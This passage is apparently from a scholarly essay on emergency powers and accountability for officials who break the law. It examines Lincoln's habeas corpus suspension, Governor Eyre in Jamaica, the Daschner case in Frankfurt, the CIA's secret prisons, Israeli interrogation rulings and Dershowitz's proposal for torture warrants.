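Merryman's arrest was one of many by the military. Ragsdale puts the total clearly above 10,000 and reports that some historians have estimated three times as many. Mark Neely, whose *The Fate of Liberty* (1991) is the standard study, concluded that there were more arrests than earlier historians had believed but that far fewer of them were political. Most of the prisoners were blockade-runners, residents of Confederate states, deserters, draft dodgers and others like them, according to EBSCO's *Civil War and race relations*. The arrests of newspaper editors and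 politicians caused most of the public anger.

Congress legislated on 3 March 1863, 22 months after the order to Scott. The U.S. Congress' *An Act relating to Habeas Corpus* provided that during the rebellion the president "is authorized" to suspend the writ whenever he judged that public safety required it. Legislators could vote for those words whether they thought Congress was granting the power or the president already had it. One senator objected to any grant, arguing in a speech reprinted in Oxford University Press' *American Constitutionalism* (2013) that Congress could no more give this power to the president than to a Supreme Court judge.

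The Act attached conditions that Lincoln's own orders had lacked. The secretaries of state and war had to give federal judges lists of the civilians they were holding in states where the courts still functioned. If a grand jury met and ended its session without indicting a listed prisoner, the judge had to release that prisoner once he or she took an oath of allegiance. An officer who refused to obey the release order faced at least six months in jail and a fine of at least $500. If the government failed to supply a prisoner's name within twenty days, any citizen could petition for that prisoner's release on the same terms.

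In return, officials could defend any civil or criminal case over a search, seizure, arrest or imprisonment during the rebellion by showing that they had acted on an order from the president or under his authority. They could also move such cases from state courts, where local juries might be hostile, to federal ones. Plaintiffs had two years to sue. The statute thus made the emergency power legal for future arrests and indemnified officials for past ones.

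The indemnity mattered because suspending the writ does not make an arrest lawful. In *Griffin v. Wilcox* (1863), a man who had already been freed sued for damages. The Indiana Supreme Court reasoned that suspension takes away a prisoner's means of getting out, but the officer who made an illegal arrest remains liable for it. Lincoln had understood suspension more broadly, as permission to make arrests that would otherwise be illegal.

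### *Milligan*, and who paid for the arrests

In October 1864 the army arrested Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer who opposed the war, and a military commission sentenced him to hang for conspiring against the government. A federal grand jury met in Indiana that winter and did not indict him. Milligan petitioned to be freed under the Act of 1863. The Supreme Court ordered his release in April 1866, a year after the fighting ended, and published its reasons that December.

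The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Milligan* that a prisoner kept his right to release even if the government had failed to put him on the list. All nine justices agreed that the commission had no authority to try Milligan. Five also held that even Congress could not have authorised the military to try a civilian in a state that was neither invaded nor in rebellion and whose federal courts were open. The ruling concerned trials and did not settle whether Lincoln had been entitled to suspend the writ in 1861, which the Court has never decided directly.

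Congress responded in March 1867 with another statute, which validated the president's wartime orders on martial law, military trials and arrests. Milligan nevertheless sued the general who had arrested him and the officers who had tried him. The judge told the jury that an act of Congress could not be a complete justification if the Constitution had forbidden the trial. In 1871 the jury found for Milligan and awarded him five dollars.

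In 1884 the U.S. Supreme Court considered the indemnity in *Mitchell v. Clark*, a landlord's suit for rent that his tenant had paid to the army on a general's order. The Court upheld the two-year limit on such suits, which bound both state and federal courts, so the landlord had sued too late. Justice Samuel Miller explained that Congress may protect officials afterwards for anything it could have authorised beforehand. Lincoln had relied on the same principle when he asked Congress to ratify his expansion of the army.

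This gives ratification a legal limit that critics say Gross's model lacks. If Congress could never have authorised an act, it cannot fully excuse that act later. The limit did little for the prisoners, because many had been unable to sue within two years and five dollars was too little to deter any general.

### Law-breaker or holder of a constitutional power

Daniel Farber argues in *Lincoln's Constitution* (2003) that Lincoln sometimes exceeded his legal powers and sought ratification from Congress, but did not claim a right to override the law. Gross also uses Lincoln as an example of an official who acts first and seeks approval afterwards, though Gross recognises that Lincoln also claimed constitutional authority. Lincoln's enlargement of the army supports this reading, because he announced it publicly, admitted it might be illegal, and accepted that Congress had to decide.

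Lincoln denied that he had violated any law by suspending habeas corpus. His attorney general, Edward Bates, then argued at length that the president could lawfully suspend the privilege for people he arrested in connection with the rebellion. Both positions are evidence against reading the suspension as a case of openly breaking the law and submitting to judgment. Lincoln also began with a secret order and ignored the chief justice's ruling on it, which an official submitting to judgment would not usually do.

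On the rival reading, Lincoln claimed an inherent constitutional power to do whatever the emergency required. The Hodges letter supports this, as does a public letter of June 1863 to Erastus Corning and other New York Democrats, in which Lincoln defended military arrests and argued that the Constitution applies differently during a rebellion. But this reading doesn't easily explain why he asked Congress to ratify anything, why he conceded in 1862 that he had acted without authority of law, or why he cited the March 1863 statute when he suspended the writ nationwide that September in *Proclamation 104*. If he was sure of his own power, he could have left the statute out, although he may have cited it only as extra support.

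The conflict mostly disappears when the measures are considered separately. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and approve spending, so Lincoln could hardly claim those powers and had to ask for approval. It does not specify who can suspend habeas corpus, and Lincoln claimed that power himself. He relied on a clause written for rebellions, so his claim was narrower than one to an inherent power to do anything necessary. The suspension clause is a legalised emergency power, and Lincoln and Taney disagreed about who held it. On habeas corpus, then, Lincoln is a better example of accommodation than of Gross's model.

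### Who judged Lincoln, and when

Lincoln alone decided in April 1861 that the danger justified suspension, and he left individual arrests to officers whose judgment varied widely. He also chose when Congress would meet. There were practical reasons for waiting, since some members had far to travel and some states had not yet held elections, but Currie quotes Farber's observation that the delay "gave Lincoln more time to control war policy". The argument that the danger could not wait for Congress was strong in April 1861 but weak by September 1862, because Congress had by then sat for a month in 1861 and for more than seven months after that.

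Taney's was the only prominent attempt to check the suspension in its first weeks, and it failed when his marshal was refused entry at the gate of the fort. Every effective judgment came later. When Lincoln disclosed the suspension to Congress, he defended it in general terms and gave no account of Merryman's arrest or anyone else's. Gross wants the public to judge a particular act on its facts, which was hardly possible with more than 10,000 arrests.

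Lincoln himself risked impeachment or losing re-election. The Democratic platform of 1864 condemned military arrests in states where the civil courts were working, and voters re-elected him. His re-election could count as ratification, but voters were also choosing how to end the war and whether to end slavery, so it is hard to tell from the result what they thought of the arrests. The officers had more reason to worry about lawsuits, until the Act of 1863 removed most of that risk.

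In the Corning letter, Lincoln answered the fear that such measures would outlast the war. He wrote that he could no more believe this than believe that a man would acquire such a taste for emetics during an illness that he would live on them once he was well. He was right about the statute, since Congress had limited the power to "the present rebellion" and it ended with the rebellion, but his constitutional argument had no such limit.

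Gross remarks that later presidents took up Lincoln's claim of inherent power and not his request for forgiveness. Harry Truman is a partial exception. The day after he seized the steel mills without statutory authority in 1952, he told Congress that it might prefer another course. But his lawyers defended the seizure as an exercise of presidential power, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Richard Nixon is a clearer example of what Gross describes. In a 1977 interview with David Frost about burglary and surveillance of domestic dissidents, Nixon quoted Lincoln's Hodges letter to support his view that an act is not illegal when the president does it.

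Lincoln had made the broader claim himself, so these presidents did not distort his example. The Supreme Court had also given the claim some support. In the *Prize Cases* of 1863, it upheld the blockade mainly on the ground that the president had acted lawfully from the start, and treated ratification by Congress as a second ground. A government lawyer can cite that holding in the next emergency, whereas a president who relies on Lincoln's request for ratification must first concede that the act may be illegal.

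## Whether publics judge officials who break the law: Jamaica, Frankfurt and the CIA

Lincoln's re-election is weak evidence of how a public responds when it learns the facts of one illegal act. Gross's model works only if that response is fair and officials are willing to face it. Better evidence on both points comes from a colonial governor's reprisals in Jamaica, a German police chief's order to threaten a kidnapper, and the secret prisons that the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran after 2001.

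### Governor Eyre and the Morant Bay rebellion

Slavery ended in Jamaica in the 1830s, but thirty years later planters still dominated the island's elected House of Assembly. One member, George William Gordon, was the son of a white landowner and an enslaved woman, and he campaigned for social reform. *Edward John Eyre and the Conflict of Laws* (Handford, 2008) traces Gordon's quarrel with the governor, Edward John Eyre, to 1862, when Eyre dismissed him as a magistrate after he complained publicly about conditions in the town of Morant Bay.

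On 11 October 1865 the volunteer militia at Morant Bay shot seven people in a crowd that Paul Bogle, a black preacher, had led to the courthouse. The crowd burned the building and killed 18 people, including the governor's local representative. Governor Eyre declared martial law over the surrounding county but left out Kingston, the largest town. Over the following weeks his forces killed 439 people, flogged some 600 and burned about 1,000 houses.

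Eyre had Gordon arrested in Kingston, where the ordinary courts could have tried him, and shipped to Morant Bay, which was under martial law. A court martial under a junior lieutenant convicted him of high treason on 21 October, relying heavily on evidence that an ordinary court would have excluded. Soldiers hanged him two days later.

Eyre reported this openly to London, writing in a dispatch that Gordon was "the chief cause and origin of the whole rebellion". But he presented all his actions as his duty and never conceded that any of them were illegal, so he resembles General Jackson at New Orleans more than the official Gross has in mind.

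### Who indemnified the governor

The Assembly met on 7 November and by 10 November had passed an act indemnifying officials for everything they had done in good faith to suppress the rebellion since the proclamation of martial law. Eyre, as governor, assented to it himself.

In 1863 the electoral register held 1,799 names in a population of about 450,000, or one person in 250. The law set a property test, not a colour bar, and black smallholders had helped to elect Gordon, so Handford's description of the voters as white men of the planter class is a little too simple. Still, few of the people whom soldiers had flogged or burned out of their homes could have voted, and the legislators who forgave Eyre mostly represented people who believed he had saved their lives.

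Jamaicans had no later chance to reconsider. Gross expects the public to judge once it is calm, but the Assembly gave its approval thirty days after the courthouse burned. It then abolished itself at Eyre's urging, although no other body could have withdrawn the approval, and the island became a Crown colony with an appointed legislature.

The British government could have disallowed the indemnity, as it did a companion act on martial law. Handford writes that the Westminster Parliament affirmed the indemnity, but *Law Officers to Colonial Office*, a February 1867 letter from the government's own lawyers, records that the act had been left to operate by Order in Council, with no confirming statute. By the lawyers' account, no elected body outside Jamaica voted on it.

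### What the British public did with the facts

Reports of the reprisals reached England in November 1865, and within weeks the government announced a royal commission. Its three members held 51 days of hearings in Jamaica. In June 1866 they praised Eyre for ending the rising quickly but condemned the punishments as excessive. They did not find sufficient proof that Gordon had been involved in the outbreak, and they did not decide whether his execution was legal. The colonial secretary, Edward Cardwell, dismissed Eyre, who never held public office again.

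Handford follows the leading articles in *The Times* over these months, which are some of the best evidence that a public can learn. In December 1865 the newspaper's writers thought that the attack had been planned and that Eyre's measures had saved the island. By late January they had read about Gordon's trial and doubted that he should have died. In March they accepted that officers had committed "cruelties of which it is impossible to think without shuddering". Gross hopes for this kind of revision. Yet the newspaper's writers opposed every attempt to prosecute Eyre, both before and after they changed their minds about the facts.

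The Jamaica Committee made the attempts. Its leading members included the philosopher John Stuart Mill and the scientists Charles Darwin and Thomas Huxley. Thomas Carlyle and John Ruskin led a rival committee in Eyre's defence, with support from Charles Dickens. Because the attorney general would not act, Mill and another member of Parliament, Peter Taylor, had to prosecute in their own names.

The committee began with the two officers most responsible for Gordon's court martial. In April 1867 a London grand jury, the panel that then decided whether a case should go to trial, refused to indict them. Magistrates at Market Drayton, a country town near where Eyre was living, had already refused a warrant against him for murder, and the local church rang its bells. In 1868 the committee used an 1802 statute on crimes by officials abroad to bring the case before a second grand jury, which also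 declined to indict on 2 June.

The grand jurors gave no reasons, so nobody can tell whether they thought Eyre innocent or thought him guilty and forgave him. They may also have misunderstood the law. Justice Colin Blackburn had told them that his fellow judges agreed with his view of martial law, but six days later the lord chief justice, Alexander Cockburn, announced in open court that he disagreed with it. *The Times* thought Eyre would have stood trial if Cockburn had instructed the jury.

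The one remaining route was a civil suit. Alexander Phillips, a black Jamaican of independent means, had been treated much like Gordon but had survived. Soldiers arrested him in Kingston, took him to Morant Bay on the same ship, flogged him and released him without a trial. He sued Eyre in England for assault and false imprisonment, and refused an offer of money to drop the case.

Eyre relied on the indemnity. Phillips's lawyers replied that a governor could not cancel his own liability by assenting to a bill. In January 1869 the Court of Queen's Bench held in *Phillips v Eyre* that he could, and an appeal court agreed in June 1870. Justice James Willes reasoned in the appeal that the rule against judging one's own cause applies to courts and not to legislatures. Otherwise, he thought, legislators could not benefit from the laws they passed, nor could the people they represented. He also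 relied on the principle of ratification that the United States Supreme Court applied fourteen years later in *Mitchell v. Clark*. Since the indemnity had made Eyre's acts lawful in Jamaica, an English court could not award damages for them.

Willes's argument works for a legislature that answers to the people whom officials have injured, but he did not ask whether Jamaica's did. Under Gross's model, victims can still win damages in court until officials are indemnified. In Jamaica, they had that chance for only four weeks from the start of martial law. In 1872 the House of Commons voted to pay Eyre's legal costs.

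### The note in the Frankfurt police file

The closest modern case to Gross's model began on 27 September 2002, when Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, killed an eleven-year-old boy in Frankfurt and demanded a million euros from the family as if the child were alive. The European Court of Human Rights described what followed in detail in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010). The police watched Gäfgen collect the ransom and arrested him on 30 September. He told them that other kidnappers were holding the boy.

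Early the next morning Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, ordered a detective to threaten Gäfgen with considerable pain, and was prepared to have the threat carried out. About ten minutes after the detective made the threat, Gäfgen revealed where he had hidden the body.

Daschner had given similar orders once the previous evening and twice that morning. His heads of department had resisted and proposed more questioning and a meeting with the boy's family instead. Their resistance delayed the order overnight, but he then bypassed them and went to a detective, who complied.

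The same day, Daschner wrote a note for the police file recording what he had ordered and why. He wrote that he believed the boy, if still alive, was in great danger from hunger and cold, and that he wanted only to save him, not to help the prosecution.

In December 2004 the Frankfurt Regional Court convicted the detective of coercion and Daschner of inciting it. The judges rejected the necessity defence. They held that human dignity is absolute and nobody may weigh it against other interests, even a child's life. Fourteen months later the Federal Constitutional Court relied on the same guarantee when it struck down the power to shoot down hijacked airliners. But Daschner's sentence was very mild. He received a caution and a fine of €10,800, which he would have to pay only if he offended again. The court gave him credit for his motive, for his exhaustion, and for having taken responsibility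 in the note. He later became head of the police authority for technology, logistics and administration.

Much of the Daschner case matches Gross's proposal. Daschner recorded a forbidden act while he could still have tried to conceal it, and an independent court examined the facts, condemned the act and treated him leniently. The court created no power that another police chief could use. From Daschner, his subordinates and the trial, the judges learned far more about his decision than Congress ever learned about Lincoln's arrests.

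The case also differs from Gross's model. Daschner wrote his note for a file, and the public learned of it from the press months later. Gross insists that officials admit they acted illegally, but Daschner admitted only what he had done and argued that necessity justified it. He was judged by a criminal court that had to apply an absolute rule, and no legislature or electorate decided whether to forgive him.

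Daschner may also have given up less by being candid than it seems. Gäfgen, the detective, several heads of department and a police doctor all knew about the order, so he must have expected to be found out. In that case, even a small reduction in the sentence would make confessing worthwhile. His example is therefore weak evidence about officials who can rely on their colleagues to keep quiet.

### A penalty that was too light

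Gäfgen, by then serving a life sentence for murder, complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In June 2010 its Grand Chamber held that the threat was inhuman treatment but not torture, and that Germany had not done enough about it. According to ECHR Blog's *Gäfgen Grand Chamber Judgment* (2010), the vote was eleven to six.

The majority called the fines "almost token" and the punishment "manifestly disproportionate" to the breach, and thought it would not deter other officers in a future crisis. They repeated that a state should suspend officials while it investigates them for ill-treatment and dismiss them if they are convicted, so Daschner's later appointment gave them strong doubts about how seriously Germany had taken his offence. They also criticised the German courts for leaving Gäfgen's compensation claim undecided for more than three years. In 2011 a Frankfurt court awarded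 him €3,000.

This judgment leaves European governments little room for the mercy that Gross wants the public to be able to show. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that has convicted an official of ill-treatment must give him more than a token punishment, however good his motive.

Both positions have a drawback, because a light sentence shows the next police chief that he can give the same order without serious consequences, while a heavy one gives him a reason to leave nothing in the file. The European Court of Human Rights partly reconciled the two when it distinguished Daschner from officers who had tried to conceal brutality, for whom it thought prison more appropriate. A court can punish an open offender seriously and still leave officials a reason to be open, provided that it punishes concealment much more severely.

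There was little sign that the German public would have been stricter than the trial judges. Lutz Oette represented the Redress Trust, a human rights organisation that intervened in the case to support the absolute ban on torture. In *Gäfgen before the European Court of Human Rights*, he recalls angry letters from members of the public who denounced the interveners for trying to protect a child murderer. Letters are weaker evidence than a survey, but these suggest that some people were judging Gäfgen, although the case was about what the police had done to him.

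### How the CIA avoided having to confess

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad. The Senate intelligence committee published a summary of its investigation in December 2014. The committee counted at least 119 prisoners and found that interrogators had used coercive methods on at least 39 of them.

The CIA's lawyers at first considered a position close to Daschner's. In a draft memorandum of November 2001, they discussed whether an officer who saved many lives by torturing someone could plead necessity at trial. By July 2002 they wanted more certain protection, and drafted a letter asking the attorney general to promise in advance not to prosecute. The head of the Justice Department's criminal division refused to give such a promise.

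On 1 August 2002 another part of the same department, the Office of Legal Counsel, gave them nearly as much. The office writes legal opinions that the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. In one secret memorandum its lawyers defined torture so narrowly that few acts would count, and added that necessity or the president's powers as commander-in-chief might excuse even those. In a second they approved particular methods for use on one named prisoner.

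Such an opinion works like a legalised emergency power, except that no legislature has voted for it, no judge has reviewed it and the public does not know it exists. Jack Goldsmith took over the office in 2003 and withdrew the first memorandum in June 2004, soon after the press obtained it. He later wrote that the office could in effect pardon officials in advance.

An official with a favourable legal opinion has little reason to confess. Prosecutors would have to persuade a jury to convict someone for trusting the government's lawyers, and those prosecutors work for the department that gave the advice. The opinion may protect the official only as long as he says he believed it. If he follows Gross and announces that he knew the act was illegal, he gives up his best defence.

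Congress wrote this incentive into a statute. The Detainee Treatment Act of December 2005 banned cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment of prisoners. It also gave officials a defence in criminal and civil cases over interrogations of suspected foreign terrorists, if the government had authorised the methods and determined at the time that they were lawful. The defence applies only if the official did not know the methods were illegal and an ordinary sensible person would not have known either. Good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice counts as an important factor. An officer who knowingly broke the law and came forward therefore cannot use the defence.

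In June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that the minimum standards of the Geneva Conventions covered the conflict with al-Qaeda, which exposed interrogators to war-crimes charges. Congress responded in October with the Military Commissions Act. The act narrowed the definition of war crimes, retroactively to 1997, and extended the 2005 defence to war-crimes charges over acts since 11 September 2001. It also barred foreign prisoners whom the government had classed as enemy combatants from suing over their treatment.

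Most legislators had little official information when they voted for the first of these provisions. The Senate committee reported that, until 6 September 2006, the CIA had briefed only the committee's chairman and vice-chairman on the interrogations. On that day President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the secret prisons but insisted that the United States did not torture. Newspapers had reported on the prisons before then, but neither the electorate that re-elected Bush in 2004 nor Congress in 2005 had the kind of account that Daschner put in his file on the first day.

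Barack Obama published several of the legal opinions in April 2009 and promised not to prosecute officers who had relied on them in good faith. His attorney general, Eric Holder, then asked a federal prosecutor, John Durham, to look for cases in which interrogators had gone beyond the advice. Durham reviewed the treatment of 101 prisoners and recommended full criminal investigations into two deaths. Holder closed both in August 2012 without charges, because he did not think the admissible evidence could secure a conviction. Durham had also investigated a senior CIA officer's order to destroy 92 videotapes, and nobody was charged. The Justice Department's ethics office found in 2009 that the two lawyers chiefly responsible for the first memorandum had committed professional misconduct, but a senior official reduced the finding to poor judgment.

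There is a respectable argument for not punishing the interrogators. Officers cannot research constitutional law before each decision, and if they risk prison for following official advice, they may stop asking for it. Responsibility would then fall on the lawyers who advised them. But the lawyers could answer that they had only given an opinion on facts supplied by the CIA, some of which the Senate committee found to be wrong. Responsibility was so divided that nobody had both carried out the acts and accepted that they were illegal, as Gross's model requires.

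When the details did come out, the public was fairly tolerant. In a Pew Research Center poll taken just after the Senate committee published its findings, 51% of Americans thought the CIA's methods were justified and 29% thought they were not. Some of the 51% may have reached that view after weighing the evidence, as Gross would want. But the poll came twelve years after the first memoranda, when no vote or trial depended on the answer.

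### Experiments on voters

Many things affect how people vote in real elections, so political scientists have tested voters with invented candidates. In Graham and Svolik's *Democracy in America* (2020), 1,691 American voters made 21,604 choices between pairs of candidates for a state legislature. The researchers randomly varied the candidates' party, policies, age, profession and other traits. In some pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as that a governor of the candidate's own party should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

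The undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 percentage points, from 50% to 38.3%. When the researchers counted only contests with the combinations of party and policy that are usual in real elections, the loss fell to 3.5 points. When a candidate of the voter's own party took such a position while running against the other party, support fell from 63.1% to 54.8%, so only about 13% of the candidate's supporters deserted.

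Ignorance does not explain this, because the vast majority of respondents had correctly identified the practices as undemocratic one to three weeks earlier. They also punished candidates more for an extramarital affair or unpaid taxes than for violating democratic principles. *Do citizens care more about deliberative values than electoral democracy* (2026), a survey experiment with 5,303 people in the United States, England, Germany and Italy, found a similar pattern. Participants disapproved significantly more of violations of the norms of public debate than of rhetoric that undermines elections.

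Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, Montana's 2017 vote for a seat in Congress. The day before the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many Montanans had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare them with people who voted after hearing the news. The assault lost him votes only in politically moderate precincts, and he won.

These findings concern Gross's model only indirectly. The invented candidates wanted an advantage for their party, while Gross's official claims to have prevented a disaster, and voters might reasonably forgive the official more easily. The average effect can also mislead in either direction. *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline* (Scoggins 2022) combined many such experiments and found that respondents reliably punish undemocratic behaviour overall, but that the average hides an important subset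 of contests.

A Polish experiment comes closer to the order of events that Gross proposes. Jacob (2024), in *Citizens as a democratic safeguard*, followed the sequence of a presidential election, in which voters choose a leader, see what the leader does and then vote again. Respondents firmly disliked attacks on electoral institutions, even by politicians of their own party, but Jacob found no group of voters whose dislike changed how they voted. Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen (2025), in *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding*, also studied Poland, but found that people with a strongly liberal understanding of democracy were more likely to punish candidates who violated it, including candidates of their own party. How well a public judges its officials would then depend on how many such voters the country has.

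Most of this research presents voters with a finished violation. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, objects that real officials usually proceed step by step. A detention programme can also grow gradually over several years. Northwestern University's *Financial interests trump democracy* (2026) describes an experiment in which Americans often put their financial interests ahead of their commitment to democratic norms. A government that claims to have saved lives can also appeal to voters' interest in safety, which is stronger than their interest in money.

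In *How Violations of Electoral Integrity Undermine Partisan Attachments*, Aarslew (2026) confirmed that few people will vote against their own party to defend democracy, but found that violations still alienate the party's base and can soften its hostility to the other side. People revised their attachment mainly when the information came from their own side. If this also holds for emergency measures, a leader's own confession would be unusually damaging, because supporters who dismiss an opponent's accusation would have to believe it. Gross's public would then judge more seriously after a confession than after a leak, and the leader would have one more reason not to confess.

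## Israel's interrogation ruling and Dershowitz's torture warrants

Gross's model depends on officials confessing afterwards, but an interrogator who works in a closed room has little reason to confess. Alan Dershowitz would require the interrogator to ask a judge for a warrant first. He came up with the idea in Israel in the late 1980s, when the government was trying to bring its security service's interrogations under the law. Israel has since tried both official permission in advance and a ban that still allows an individual interrogator a legal defence, so its experience is relevant to both proposals.

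### The Landau Commission

In 1987 the Israeli government set up a commission of inquiry under Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court. Interrogators of the General Security Service (Shin Bet) had used physical force on terrorism suspects and then lied about it under oath when the suspects disputed their confessions.

The commission saw three ways of dealing with this, which *Tortured Reasoning* (Dershowitz 2004) quotes at length. The state could leave the service in a "twilight zone" outside the law. It could take "the way of the hypocrites" and claim to obey the law while ignoring what interrogators did. Or the law could set a framework for their work. The commission chose the framework and concluded that an interrogator who needed information to save lives could apply "a moderate degree of physical pressure", as long as it fell short of torture and was proportionate to the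 danger. The commission put its guidelines in a secret part of the report. The government approved them, and interrogators needed permission from senior officers.

No statute authorised any of this. The commission relied on the necessity defence, which Dershowitz thought was the most lawless doctrine available. As he understands it, the defence is for someone who faces a sudden choice of evils and has no time to ask the authorities, whereas a service that interrogates suspects every week has plenty of time. He also noticed that the commission refused to extend the defence to perjury, although the interrogators had believed lying was just as necessary to their work.

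### What the judges refused and what they left open

Twelve years later, nine judges heard seven petitions against the system, two from human rights organisations and five on behalf of individual suspects. One man had died after an interrogation. The government argued that an act done out of necessity is not a crime, so an interrogator's superiors could tell him in advance when the defence would apply.

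Aharon Barak, president of the Supreme Court of Israel, rejected that argument in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999). He held that the law gave the service's interrogators only the powers of police officers. Those powers cover only fair and reasonable interrogation, and the ban on torture and on cruel or degrading treatment has no exceptions. The necessity defence did not add to these powers, because Barak considered it "an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event", which cannot support standing instructions. The defence can relieve an official of criminal liability, but only a statute can authorise the official to infringe someone's rights.

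But the judges were prepared to accept that an interrogator facing charges could plead necessity. The defence could apply even if a bomb was set to explode in days or weeks, provided that the danger was certain to materialise and there was no other way to prevent it. The judges also left parliament free to pass a law giving interrogators such powers, subject to Israel's constitutional laws. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Supreme Court*, a summary of the ruling, the attorney general could set guidelines for himself on when not to bring charges.

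The ruling left interrogators to act at their own risk, much as Gross recommends. Dershowitz admired the judges' courage but thought the ruling was unfair to interrogators, who would have to guess how a court might later judge a close case. He wanted them to apply to a judge for a warrant beforehand whenever there was time.

### A defence that nobody had to plead

The Israeli parliament did not pass such a statute in the years that followed. The attorney general issued a directive on when necessity would excuse an interrogator, and the service wrote internal guidelines based on it. These let interrogators consult their superiors before using what officials call "special means". An interrogator who does so is hardly improvising, so the practice came close to the advance permission the judges had refused.

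One complaint reached the Supreme Court of Israel in *HCJ 9018/17* (2018). In September 2012 the service was holding Firas Tbeish, a Palestinian it suspected of belonging to Hamas. It believed that he knew where a cell had hidden more than ten weapons and that the cell was planning another attack. Interrogators used special means on two days, and Tbeish gave information that led to a large number of weapons. A military judge later accepted a plea agreement for 36 months in prison, explaining that he would normally have imposed a far more severe sentence but had taken the "exceptional interrogation" into account.

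Tbeish complained of torture in April 2013. An official inspector questioned ten of the interrogators in early 2016. They admitted using special means but denied much of what Tbeish described. In September 2016 the director for complaints closed the case because she thought the necessity defence covered what they had done. The Supreme Court dismissed Tbeish's petition in November 2018 and left the guidelines in place.

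The weapons were real, and interrogators may well have prevented an attack. But the case differed considerably from the one judges had imagined in 1999, because the evidence of an imminent attack was intelligence and a polygraph test. The Jerusalem Post reported that rulings in 2017 had already significantly broadened the "ticking bomb" defence.

The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel (2021), which brought the 1999 case, counted more than 1,300 complaints to the justice ministry since 2001, which had led to two criminal investigations and no indictments. The Jerusalem Post gives the same number of complaints and also found no indictments. In an earlier fact sheet, the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel (2019) cited the ministry's own figure that handling a complaint takes 39 months on average. It added that nobody records security interrogations, so an investigator usually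 has only the suspect's word against the interrogator's.

The committee is a campaigning organisation, and a complaint is not proof of abuse. When an earlier report counted more than 500 complaints, the justice ministry replied that it "distorts reality", according to ABA Journal's *Groups*. These numbers don't show how often interrogators used force, or how often they had good reason to. But no complaint had brought an interrogator before a criminal court, so officials decided in closed files whether the danger was real, and no interrogator had to persuade a judge of it.

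This is a problem for anyone who would rely on the defence alone. In *Torture Warrants, Self-Defense, and Necessity*, Allhoff prefers the defence to warrants because it keeps people accountable while allowing for extreme emergencies. It can do both only if prosecutors bring some cases to trial.

### Dershowitz's argument, premise by premise

Dershowitz renewed his proposal in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It rests on three premises:

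1. Officials already torture suspects in secret, and they would certainly do so if they thought it would prevent a mass killing.
2. Torture that officials hide and deny is worse for a democracy than torture that they have to record and answer for.
3. A warrant would fix responsibility on a named person and would reduce the total amount of torture.

Dershowitz concludes that if a democracy is going to use torture, it should require a warrant for it. He complains that critics ignore the "if". He writes that he is against torture "as a normative matter", and in *Torture Without Visibility and Accountability is Worse Than With It*, a reply to the law professor Seth Kreimer, he adds that he would prefer American courts to declare all forms of it unconstitutional. He thinks warrants would even help achieve this, because opponents could challenge the first one in court, while a practice that the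 government denies is hard to challenge.

Some readers doubt Dershowitz's disclaimer. Allen (2005) points out in *Warrant to Torture?* that Dershowitz suggested in *Why Terrorism Works* (2002) that absolute opposition to torture may rest more on "historical and aesthetic considerations" than on morality or logic. That passage does sound like a defence of torture, but his conditional claim could be true whatever he thinks of the practice, so it has to be tested separately.

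The first premise was largely right about the United States, as the record of the CIA's secret prisons later confirmed. Dershowitz's evidence of current practice came from March 2003 newspaper reports on how American interrogators treated captured al-Qaeda suspects. For the prediction, he relied partly on a show of hands at his lectures, where almost everyone expected officials to torture a terrorist who knew where a bomb was. For the second premise, he cites the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. He thinks leaders there signaled that they wanted results, without ordering anything they would have to defend, and the government then punished low-ranking soldiers.

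The third premise is a prediction, and Dershowitz supports it with examples from wiretapping. In the early 1960s the attorney general could approve a national security wiretap on his own, and the government tapped Martin Luther King's telephones. Dershowitz is confident that no judge would have signed a warrant on such flimsy evidence as the government had. In *The Torture Warrant* (2004), he says he would reconsider if warrants turned out to increase torture, but he cannot see how they could, since they only add another level of review.

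### Who signs, on what evidence, and with what protection

Dershowitz prefers that a judge issue the warrant, because judges, unlike interrogators, are supposed to weigh liberty against security. He would also accept a warrant from a senior member of the executive, since his main concern is that somebody accountable signs it. The judge could authorise only non-lethal methods, and only in an extreme case.

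Dershowitz is less clear about how much evidence a warrant would require. Allen found that Dershowitz moves between "compelling evidence" and "probable cause", the much lower standard for an ordinary search. Allen also notes, following Kreimer, that it is unclear whether a judge could issue a warrant against a suspect or only against a convicted terrorist.

A torture warrant would protect both the suspect and the interrogator. The suspect would first have the chance to talk, and if he refused, prosecutors could not use what he said under torture, or anything it led them to, against him. The interrogator would have a ruling in advance, so he would no longer risk prison by guessing what a court might decide.

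### Would personal risk make interrogators more careful?

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of English who wrote a well-known book about pain and torture, attacks the legal protection that a warrant would give the interrogator. In *Five Errors in the Reasoning of Alan Dershowitz* (2004), she treats the threat of prison as a test of the interrogator's certainty. An interrogator who believes that a prisoner knows where a bomb is should ask whether he is sure enough to give up his own freedom. If he is not, his evidence is too weak to justify torture. A warrant removes that test, unless the judge who signs it also agrees to go to jail.

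She has reason to worry about false certainty. In the two and a half years after September 2001, by her count, the United States detained about 5,000 foreign nationals as suspected terrorists without access to lawyers. Prosecutors charged three of them with terrorism offences, and two were acquitted. The comparison is loose, because detaining someone takes less evidence than an interrogator would need to be sure about a bomb, but the figures show how easily frightened officials suspect the wrong people.

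Scarry also doubts that warrants would add accountability. Interrogators who never apply for one, or are refused, would act as secretly as before. Those who obtain a warrant would leave a record, but it would be of little use because the judge would already have released them from the prohibition. In her account, search warrants have historically protected officers from later review.

Dershowitz replies that the interrogator's fate would depend on luck. No prosecutor would charge someone who had found the bomb, however weak his reasons, while a jury might convict someone who had excellent reasons but turned out to be wrong. He compares this with the decision on 11 September about whether to shoot down hijacked airliners, which he says nobody would want to leave to a junior pilot and have a jury judge him afterwards. The German parliament reasoned similarly in 2005 when it reserved the order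 to shoot for a minister.

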